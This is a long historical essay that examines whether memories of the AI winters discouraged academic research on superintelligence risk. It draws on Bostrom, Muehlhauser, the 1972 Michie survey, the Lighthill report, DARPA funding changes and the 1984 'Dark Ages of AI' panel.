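# Memory of AI winters as a deterrent to academic work on superintelligence risk

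## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s and has since swung between high expectations and disappointment. By the usual account, disappointment twice caused funding and interest to fall sharply, in periods that researchers came to call AI winters. Some historians and commentators hold that the people who lived through these periods learned not to make large claims about what machines would one day do. They argue that once the field stopped talking about machines as capable as people, nobody in it asked whether such machines might be dangerous. If they are right, universities neglected the risks of very advanced AI for decades for reasons that had little to do with the merits of the question.

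The best-known version of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Its first chapter suggests that the field's history may have left "a residual cultural effect" that makes many mainstream researchers hesitate to attach themselves to very ambitious goals. Bostrom relies mainly on Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher and historian of the field, who complained that concern for respectability had made his colleagues timid. But Bostrom makes the suggestion tentatively, and he never says in the chapter that the winters kept anyone from studying risk. He also observes that the field's founders expected human-level machines soon but gave no serious thought to danger, well before any winter, which counts against the claim.

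Later accounts contain other parts of the claim. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because many had "learned from the failure" of the early optimism. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the technical literature, gives a similar history and adds that early AI research largely neglected long-term safety and that few academics discussed the risks of autonomous machines. However, it attributes this to researchers' belief that those risks were far away. Neither source states the full claim, and they support different explanations.

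### Terms

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for AI and reduced interest in it after disappointed expectations. Gertler's *AI winter*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the popular dates as 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Nobody disputes the bust of the late 1980s, but sources disagree about the 1970s. Bostrom dates the first winter from the middle of that decade, whereas Nilsson's history, as Muehlhauser reports it, treats roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because the promise of applications sustained overall funding even while basic research struggled. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language-technology researchers should talk to journalists, says only that winters "are said to have occurred", and traces the report of a 1970s winter to two senior researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky.

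Human-level AI means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the 2000s, researchers who openly pursued this kind of general ability adopted the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for it. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

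The intelligence explosion is a proposed route from human-level AI to superintelligence. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, described it in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and its successors would do better still. Good thought people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Superintelligence risk is the possibility that this condition fails and people lose control of the machine, with catastrophic results. An established academic had therefore published the idea before either AI winter.

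### Three links

The claim runs through three steps:

1. The winters made AI researchers wary of large claims.
2. That wariness stopped them from discussing human-level AI.
3. Because they did not discuss human-level AI, they did not study its risks.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Researchers may have become cautious because their programs stopped improving, regardless of what was happening to their grants. Muehlhauser relays a recollection by the computer designer Danny Hillis, who visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only demonstrations. If most researchers learned caution from technical setbacks, as Hillis did, then the field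 was wary but the winters were not the cause.

Wariness need not lead to silence either. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, said in 1977 that AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". That range was too wide for anyone to hold against him, but he was still talking about the goal. Silence is also weak evidence of wariness. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications said nothing about how quickly the field would approach human-level AI, so silence was normal long before there was a bust to remember. Any change has to show up among the few who did discuss timing. In a collection of 65 published forecasts that he examined, five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971, and only three came from anyone between 1971 and 1992. The drop is suggestive, but the numbers are tiny, and he warns that the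 collection's compilers may have searched mostly within their own social circles.

The step from silence about human-level AI to neglect of its risks may be the weakest. The pioneers talked freely about human-level AI and mostly ignored the danger, so open talk was not enough to produce risk research. Nor was talk among AI researchers strictly necessary, since others could take up the question. Chalmers lists several academics who did, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. But these were exceptions. Chalmers found that philosophers and cognitive scientists, like AI researchers, had neglected the intelligence explosion, and he guessed that the reason was its "highly speculative flavor". He does not mention winters. Most philosophers had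 no AI grants to lose and no failed AI forecasts to live down, so their neglect needs some other explanation, which might also apply to the AI researchers.

### Reputation and money

Researchers may expect work on a topic to damage their reputation or their funding. Colleagues may ridicule them, a hiring committee may prefer a safer candidate, and a referee may reject a paper as science fiction. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that AI had always been on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Researchers in such a field have reason to police one another. Funding can be lost when an agency refuses a proposal, or when a researcher who expects a refusal never writes one. Bostrom describes both kinds of damage after the bust of the late 1980s, when private investors avoided ventures labelled AI, and academics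 and their funders came to dislike the label as well.

The channels affect different people. A tenured professor has little to fear from a hiring committee but still needs grants to pay students and buy machines, while a philosopher can manage without large grants but still has to get papers past referees. The channels may also have operated in different decades. If Nilsson is right that overall funding held up after 1975, then most American researchers came out of the 1970s mainly with embarrassment over failed forecasts, which works through reputation. British researchers did lose funding, because their government cut support after 1973.

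Researchers may also fear more than one kind of damage to their reputations. Bostrom remarks that forecasters tend to place radical change about twenty years ahead, and that twenty years may be close to what remains of a forecaster's career, which limits the damage from being wrong. A researcher who feared only being proved wrong would therefore avoid predictions for the next decade but could talk quite safely about the next century. Researchers who also kept quiet about the distant possibility would have to fear a harsher penalty, imposed for treating the subject as serious at all.

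The penalty that researchers remembered from the winters was for promising too much, but the work it supposedly deterred consists of warnings. A warning about superintelligence does presuppose that such a machine can be built, so a colleague who regards the machine as fantasy may hear the old hype in a new form. The deterrence claim depends on some link like this between promises and warnings. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, records a more direct fear that discussing the risks could endanger research funding and bring on government regulation, as well as a general concern for the field's reputation. Anyone could have these worries without remembering a winter, so evidence of them would show that a deterrent existed but not where it came from.

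### Fear or disbelief

The main difficulty is that a failed forecast can lead a researcher to drop a question for two different reasons, and the journals would look the same in either case. Suppose someone predicted in 1965 that thinking machines would arrive by 1985, and they didn't. This person may still think the question worth pursuing but drop it because they expect another large claim to harm their reputation or funding. That expected harm is a deterrent. Or they may conclude that the goal is far off and that nobody can usefully study its dangers yet. That is sincere disbelief, which is what one would hope for from a scientist whose prediction had failed.

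The existing histories seldom separate what researchers believed from what they were willing to say. The phrase "learned from the failure" could refer to either. Muehlhauser also writes that by the early to mid 1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be, which is a change in belief, and to guard against over-optimistic predictions, which is a change in what they would say. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom he quotes, likewise writes that researchers learned to guard against exaggeration while older colleagues realised that their schedule had been far too optimistic. *Large Language Model Safety* describes a change in belief, stating that the winter led scientists to realise that autonomous AI was harder and more distant than they had thought. However, this is a summary of what a whole profession believed, which is hard to check.

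One person can have both motives. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), a researcher recalls entering AI in the mid to late 1980s, during what the article calls one of the field's major crises, and sitting dismayed in Stanford classes while AI researchers struggled with tasks that people do routinely. The researcher also blames public alarm about superintelligence on inaccurate accounts of recent progress, and worries that such accounts will misdirect young researchers and resources. This reads both as an honest technical judgement and as the caution of someone who has seen a bust, and it would be hard to say how much one depends on the other.

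Believing that human-level AI is distant does not settle whether to study it. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He thought that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was reason enough to think about how to influence the outcome. So a researcher who stayed away out of sincere disbelief must also have believed something else, such as that an intelligence explosion was very unlikely or that work done now would be useless by the time it was needed.

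Fear among one generation of researchers can also lead to disbelief in the next. If senior researchers keep quiet about superintelligence risk to protect their reputations, their students never hear the case for taking it seriously and may sincerely dismiss it. The students' private views would then match their public ones, even though those views resulted from a deterrent that silenced their teachers twenty years earlier.

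### Evidence that could tell them apart

Private views that differ from public ones would be the most direct evidence of deterrence. A clear case would be a researcher who told friends in letters that superintelligence was a serious danger but published nothing about it for fear of the reaction. Surveys can help, because they collect opinions that respondents would not put in a paper, but they are missing for the years that matter most. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey until 2005. The surveys Bostrom reports are later still, and he cautions that their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. Some researchers interviewed in the same period would not give a date because they thought "human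 level" was ill-defined, and others were reluctant for different reasons, so a refusal to answer needs interpreting.

Later recollections are weaker evidence than records from the time. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky used McCarthy's line that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years" to describe what he had believed in about 1970. The earliest source that Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that line dates from 1981. Minsky may well have remembered correctly, but people who have watched a famous forecast fail have a motive to remember having been careful. The same caution applies to anyone who now says that they were privately worried all along.

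Proposals that researchers withdrew or disguised would show that they were still interested in superintelligence risk but thought it unsafe to say so. Someone who believed the topic was hopeless would have no reason to include it in a grant application under another name. But strong deterrence would mostly stop proposals from being written at all, which would leave no trace. A disguise can also be ordinary salesmanship, since applicants in every field describe their work in terms that funders like.

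Evidence that those who did speak were penalized would show that the fear had a basis. Penalties such as a lost job or a refused grant should be distinguished from neglect, as when Good's 1965 article was, Chalmers writes, "largely unappreciated at the time". Finding no penalties would weaken the claim without refuting it, because people are deterred by the penalties they expect, and their expectations can stay wrong for a long time if hardly anyone tests them. Those who do test them may also be the people with the least to lose, such as the tenured, the already famous and people outside AI departments.

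The last kind of evidence is the order in which researchers' beliefs, funding and public statements changed once the subject became acceptable again. If researchers began to discuss superintelligence risk as soon as respectable funders and colleagues did, but their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive did not change, then something other than disbelief had kept them quiet. If their estimates changed first, in response to new technical results, and discussion and funding followed, sincere disbelief would explain the earlier silence. New funding can also attract people who had never considered the question, and their arrival isn't evidence either way about whether others had been afraid to raise it. To distinguish these newcomers from researchers who had kept silent, we would need to check what individuals wrote and applied for before the funding arrived.

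## The failed forecasts of the 1960s and the British cuts of 1973

Some of the boldest public forecasts about AI came from its most eminent founders. In a 1957 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, Herbert Simon, who later shared a Turing Award, said that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that within a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Simon put no date on that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and another would write music that critics took seriously.

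Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people can have it in some jobs even if machines do every job better. The passage therefore does not withdraw the technical claim. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), quotes another statement by Simon from 1960 that is harder to read as a weaker claim. Simon expected to be able to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, and to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten.

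Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more careful at first. He said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

I. J. Good went furthest, because he put dates on the intelligence explosion itself. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. In 1962 he named 1978 and estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 date. Good made this revision before the British cuts and kept publishing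 dates as he did so, which shows that a forecaster could lose confidence and still publish.

Other prominent scientists never shared the optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. In 1963 he raised the question of what people would do if machines became smarter than they are and started to take over. He answered that the problem lay far in the future and might never arise, because existing machines were so limited and it was so hard to program anything general. His disbelief in superintelligence risk was sincere and had a technical basis, and he expressed it ten years before the first supposed winter. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue the optimistic case at a panel in 1961 and asked whether he would live to see it. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon, Minsky and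 their most optimistic colleagues did not persuade most people.

### The doubtful *Life* quotation

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years", which would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. The AI historians Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck report that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal. He later said that Darrach had made it up.

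There are other reasons to distrust Darrach's article. It described Shakey, a robot at Stanford, hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, one of the researchers, told McCorduck that his group had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. It also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, so it isn't clear what Minsky denied. Minsky had said strong things in 1967, and he may have said something in 1970 that Darrach exaggerated. In any case, the quotation should not count as evidence of what AI researchers believed. The affair may also have made some of them wary of journalists, which would be a reason for public caution unrelated to funders.

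### What researchers said in 1972

Published forecasts come from people who chose to make them. The 1972 survey is valuable because it collected opinions from a wider group. Donald Michie, who ran the main British AI laboratory at Edinburgh, reported the results in *Nature* in February 1973. The respondents, as Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, describes them, were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number who chose each answer to the question of when machines would reach adult human intelligence:

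| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The 50-year group is a little artificial because respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that people who expected the machines in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, the median answer was 50 years, later than in almost all the surveys that followed. Grace concludes that AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic at first but soon came to hold views much like those of researchers in 2015.

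A second paper from 1973 is consistent with this account. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reprinted what appear to be the same survey results and also asked AI experts when particular products would arrive and whether they were desirable. The abstract opens with the statement that machines are "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues said this publicly at the field's main international conference and went straight on to study the consequences of AI for society.

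The 1972 questionnaire also included a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie does not say how many people replied, what exactly they took "takeover" to mean, or whether those who worried were the ones who expected the machines soonest. With those reservations, the replies indicate that disbelief in the danger was not general in 1972, so a deterrent could have mattered to some researchers. But most respondents expected human-level machines to be decades away, which gave even the worried ones a reason to leave the problem for later.

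*Michie Survey*, a summary by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, notes that Michie's article leaves it unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, has since used archives to clarify part of the poll's origin, finding that Michie had given the same questionnaire to participants at a meeting in June 1972, one copy for the first day and one for the last. The Rockefeller Foundation hosted the meeting at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Michie brought together ten men, mostly AI researchers from leading universities and companies, to discuss how their work might affect society.

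One participant, Cordell Green of Stanford, wrote an outline of the dangers they considered, including "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", the use of AI by "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition to build it. Michie described part of this discussion in *Nature*. He warned that city dwellers might come to depend on automated systems that nobody could fully understand or control, and suggested auditing procedures and research on programs that could analyse other programs.

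With foundation support, some of the best-placed people in AI discussed loss of control in 1972 and 1973, and one of them wrote about it in a leading scientific journal. They did not commit to anything further. In their joint statement, they acknowledged that developments in computing and automation would have increasingly important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

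### The Lighthill report

By then Michie was in serious trouble at home. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the research in British universities, had asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey AI. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973.

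Lighthill judged the parts of the field separately. He supported practical work on industrial automation and computer work that helped scientists analyse the functions of the brain. He opposed funding ambitious projects, such as building robots, that aimed to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

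The British cuts of 1973 are the best example from the 1970s of the punishment that the deterrence claim requires. Lighthill spared narrow applications and attacked the ambition to build general intelligence, so a British researcher could reasonably have concluded that the ambition was dangerous to have. Haigh, drawing on the historian Jon Agar, adds that AI researchers had made themselves vulnerable by presenting narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence, since a critic could then do great damage by denying the connection.

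Powell argues that the threat to funding also affected what researchers said about risk. Members of the Serbelloni group claimed that it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work, which she considers disingenuous because they had just spent several days doing so. She attributes the claim partly to worry about money and partly to their faith in the technology.

Powell's evidence about Michie is the order of events. In April 1971 he proposed a meeting about "possible threats to man", such as unemployment and military dangers, with a title that mentioned researchers' social responsibility. By the time the group met, he knew that Lighthill's report would threaten his funding, "responsibility" had become "implications" in the title, and Green's outline gave about as much space to benefits as to risks. This is suggestive, but Powell cites no letter in which Michie says he softened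 the agenda to protect his grants. She writes only that the report "might have influenced" him, and that more research is needed on how money and belief combined in each participant.

McCarthy's case looks different. He planned to tell the meeting that AI would help people understand the consequences of their policies much better than they could in 1972. Someone who believes this has a sincere reason to wait, though perhaps not a good one. There is also reason to doubt the remark that it was "too early to speculate". Powell takes it from the historian Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy refused to join the meeting for that reason, but the documents Powell found show that McCarthy attended.

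Michie's actions after the cuts are hard to reconcile with deterrence. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of AI. He tried to arrange follow-up conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but none took place because he could not find enough money or participants. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker who had been the one outsider in the Serbelloni group, told him that the others had shown little support for a longer study. Michie was the researcher Lighthill had hurt most, yet he kept returning to the question even though colleagues who had lost less were not interested. Their indifference might have been caution about their own funding, but nothing Powell quotes from the letters shows this.

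### ARPA's new mandate

American researchers depended on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department. During the 1960s the agency reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. It supported well-connected groups without formal competition or asking them to promise specific results.

According to an account in Communications of the ACM, in 1973 Congress prohibited the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) from funding work that was not directly related to military needs. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and AI laboratories had to give a more direct military justification for their grants. Congress acted because members had come to worry during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research. They were not reacting to Simon's chess forecast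 or other promises about AI, and the restriction applied to every science the agency funded. AI researchers who lost money may still have blamed their own field's hype, since Lighthill's attack came in the same year. But these facts do not show that American laboratories lost grants because of large claims about machine intelligence.

An earlier American cut fits the deterrence claim better, because researchers lost their funding after failing to deliver what they had promised. In 1966 a committee reviewing machine translation found that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Yet the following year Minsky made his forecast about a generation, and Good was still giving dates in 1970. If losing money for failed promises was enough to silence people, some effect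 should have been visible by then, although Minsky and Good did not work on translation and may not have felt threatened.

### Whether the 1970s were a winter at all

Haigh argues that AI as a whole had no winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, by which time one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language texts through the 1970s, whereas its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period historians usually describe as a golden age for AI.

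These figures make a general loss of interest very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about funding. Joining a special interest group costs far less than running a laboratory, and some members worked in other fields and only thought that AI might be relevant to them. Membership could triple while the typical grant shrank. Haigh presents his counts as a first step, and Muehlhauser says that collecting figures on funding was not part of his study. The main evidence on total funding is Nilsson's judgement that the promise of applications sustained it.

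Accounts of a 1970s winter and Haigh's figures can both be accurate, because the accounts came from a small part of the field. DARPA's new rules did the most damage at places that had received large contracts through informal agreements, above all MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, where money became harder to get and came with more conditions. Researchers at dozens of other universities had never had such contracts to lose.

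The elite laboratories also had most of the influence over how the field remembered the decade. Haigh points out that their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international AI conference, but Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and people from Simon's line of students accounted for six of the nine invited papers. Haigh also notes, in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977 and that all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Students elsewhere learned the subject from these people and very likely picked up their view of its history too.

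The label may have come later still. TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a machine-written summary of an interview with Haigh, attributes to him the view that MIT insiders did not describe the late 1970s as a period of global retrenchment until the 1990s. This is a weak source, but if it is right, people who had been through the bust of the late 1980s reinterpreted the 1970s because of it, and the memory of a first winter cannot have deterred anyone before the 1990s.

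Haigh's argument does not rule out deterrence. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy had made the large claims or were close to those who did, and they worked at the laboratories that DARPA's new rules affected most. Growth elsewhere in the field would not have reassured them about their own grants. They also taught many of the researchers who led AI in later decades, so caution at three universities could have spread much further than the cuts did.

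### When the forecasts stopped

Muehlhauser's collection contains three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated hardware growth to predict when computers would match it. Hardware kept improving whatever happened to AI programs, so the disappointments of the 1960s had less bearing on their method.

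The count of three may be too low. The collection comes from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had its own interest in the subject. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reports that two of the institute's researchers searched the literature systematically and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI. Muehlhauser is less confident in the search. Besides his worry about the compilers' social circles, he came across several forecasts missing from the collection while reading for his own study, and he often found discrepancies between original sources and later reports of them. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern. The count also leaves out McCarthy's "five to 500 years", from 1977, a public statement about timing but hardly a forecast.

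If the drop is real, a lack of money does not explain its timing well. Published forecasts became rare while membership of the ACM's AI group almost tripled. They stayed rare in the early 1980s, when companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. By then, a researcher who had kept quiet only because grants were scarce would have had less reason to do so. The failure of earlier forecasts is a simpler explanation. Simon had predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and the deadline passed in 1967 without one. By 1972 most of the experts surveyed put human-level AI 50 years away or more, which would have left them little to announce. The survey also came before the published Lighthill report and before Congress changed ARPA's mandate, although Michie and perhaps some other British respondents already knew that cuts were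 likely.

After the failed forecasts, researchers might have stopped making new ones because they no longer believed in early success, or because they were afraid of looking as foolish as Simon had. That fear would have persisted even if funding rose, so the timing is much stronger evidence against a fear of losing grants than against a fear of embarrassment.

Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT, said that scarce funding had led researchers to promise more. He told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI had been hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He also worried that the new fashion for AI would raise romantic expectations and end in great disappointment, as had happened before.

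## The 1984 "Dark Ages" panel and the bust that followed

By 1984 AI had become a business. The best-known expert system, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into specifications for the factory. According to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, DEC boasted that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. Investors rushed in, and one founder recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to appear about once a week.

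Governments spent heavily too. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. DARPA followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The agency chose three military applications to drive the research: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

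When the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, met in Austin in 1984, its conference was starting to feel like a trade show. *Machinery of the Mind*, a book describing the meeting, quotes a company brochure's claim that AI had "finally come of age". At the conference, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, chaired a panel on the possibility that the field was heading for disaster. AI Magazine printed the discussion the next year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

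McDermott said researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years felt "deep unease" because they worried that expectations were too high. He then described a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse as its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", and the Fifth Generation would go nowhere. Every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

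McDermott said that some people were already calling this scenario the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war. AI researchers were therefore using the term near the height of the boom, for something they feared but that had not yet happened. McDermott thought even a milder version of the scenario was unlikely, but he wanted the field to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

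### What the panel disagreed about

McDermott asked the panel whether businesses and the military expected too much of AI and, if so, who was to blame. He mentioned the charge that AI researchers claim too much, but he also asked about the public's naivety, the role of the press, and whether DARPA and its Japanese counterpart might be overexciting people in government and business. He asked whether agencies would keep funding pure research if AI succeeded commercially. Finally, he asked what each person should do to survive if things went wrong.

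Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought big business was dangerous and the press irrelevant. Large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had often only read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, and company presidents to then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak told him that he was promising too much, Schank had answered that he could probably do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he had not, and thought that fifty might not be enough.

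John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would make trouble for researchers. He thought customers might misjudge what the programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects succeeded and how often finished systems went wrong, but that they would simply become better informed. He had not met customers who believed that "super-intelligent computer programs are right around the corner". More often, he suggested a grander role for a system than the customers had imagined.

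DARPA's representative, Ron Ohlander, was also fairly confident. He expected many failures and a shakeout among companies, but enough successes to keep the government interested. Someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had sharply cut speech-understanding research in the late 1970s, after a five-year project that people saw as a failure. Ohlander replied that most of the AI program had survived and that the chances of a repeat were "nil".

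The panelists therefore did not all agree that the field would be punished for overpromising. That belief could still have deterred the researchers who held it. But in 1984 two of the people best placed to judge, a successful builder of expert systems and an official who funded such systems, told a large professional audience not to worry much.

### How restraint became a norm

McDermott's remark about respectability and crackpottery dates from eight years before the panel. It comes from *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), an article for the bulletin of the ACM's AI group. He went on to say that researchers responded to the charge of crackpottery defensively, "folding the cloak of Science about us", but that in private they were justifiably proud of their willingness to explore weird ideas, which he considered the only way to make progress. This is evidence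 from the time that researchers behaved differently in public and in private, as the deterrence claim would predict. But the researchers he described were pursuing the weird ideas, and he did not say in the passage that superintelligence was among them.

Winston, at MIT, voiced the same concern in a 1982 warning in *Fortune*, describing researchers as "whipsawed by our history". Muehlhauser quotes Crevier's observation that some older researchers also cautioned younger colleagues against overclaiming when the field recovered in the early 1980s.

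Researchers had to enforce restraint collectively because those who exaggerated suffered only part of the harm. A company or laboratory that promised too much might win a contract, but the later disappointment would hurt everyone whose work was called AI. Researchers who accepted this had a reason to correct one another, and McDermott's call for discipline made doing so a responsibility of the profession. He issued the call at the society's annual meeting in Austin, and the society's magazine then published it for people who had not attended. By the time the bust came, prominent researchers had been publicly asking for restraint for several years.

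It is less clear how many people followed the norm. Schank complained at the panel that researchers who used to argue in public now gave slick talks about how everything was solved. Senior people were urging the norm on a field they thought was ignoring it.

They meant their advice mainly for people who sold AI to businesses and the military, and for newcomers who might take the sales talk seriously. Most of the claims they wanted to discourage were about existing or imminent products. Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that expert systems already contained everything a human expert knew, and Schank had to tell him that nobody yet knew how to build such a program. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University wanted researchers to say exactly which problems their methods could solve, and he objected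 to the belief that many more rules or faster hardware would overcome the remaining difficulties.

Chandrasekaran also made the only remark on the panel that bears directly on human-level AI. He said that five years earlier AI people "used to go around talking about" how they would clone the human mind, and that this had scared him because they were mistaking big theories for strong ones. That objection is technical and doesn't depend on what funders might think. He also described such talk as a thing of the past. If he was right, it had become less common before the bust began, so the bust cannot have caused the decline.

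Schank feared a backlash more than anyone else on the panel, but he also wanted researchers to be more ambitious about science. He worried that they had forgotten they were "nowhere near the solution" and that students would think a doctorate meant building another expert system. He reminded them that AI meant making machines intelligent. A year earlier, in the magazine article *The Current State Of AI*, he had warned about the consequences of commercial failure, but he had also written that the most fascinating possibility of all was that computers would "someday surpass human beings". He called this the "ultimate fantasy". He thought creativity was the likeliest route to it and listed creativity among the issues that AI researchers should work on. A leading advocate of caution about products could therefore write about superhuman machines in the field's own magazine, though he did not discuss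 whether they would be dangerous.

The discussion of danger in Austin came from M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist for *Science*. He had just attended a seminar where laypeople discussed AI with experts including Minsky. He found the laypeople's fears as exaggerated as their hopes, and he advised researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". People expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, he said, so AI researchers should think about the effects of their work and take some kind of position as a community.

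Waldrop used "Frankenstein" to mean mainly the fear of losing one's job to a machine. His other examples were surveillance, manipulation through educational software, and a general feeling of helplessness before computers. Nobody in the published discussion took up his suggestion, and nobody warned that it would endanger grants. The panellists and their audience went back to discussing training, products and the state of the conference. Waldrop believed that if researchers had something substantial to say about these problems, reporters would have less need for sensational headlines. If he was right, public discussion of risks would have served McDermott's aim of educating the public.

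### The bust

The expert-system business failed largely because the programs were expensive to maintain. Companies that had bought them to save on experts had to hire other experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, and few other companies could afford that. A small change in knowledge or working practice could also make a program obsolete. Makers of specialised computers for running Lisp, a programming language popular in AI, lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations.

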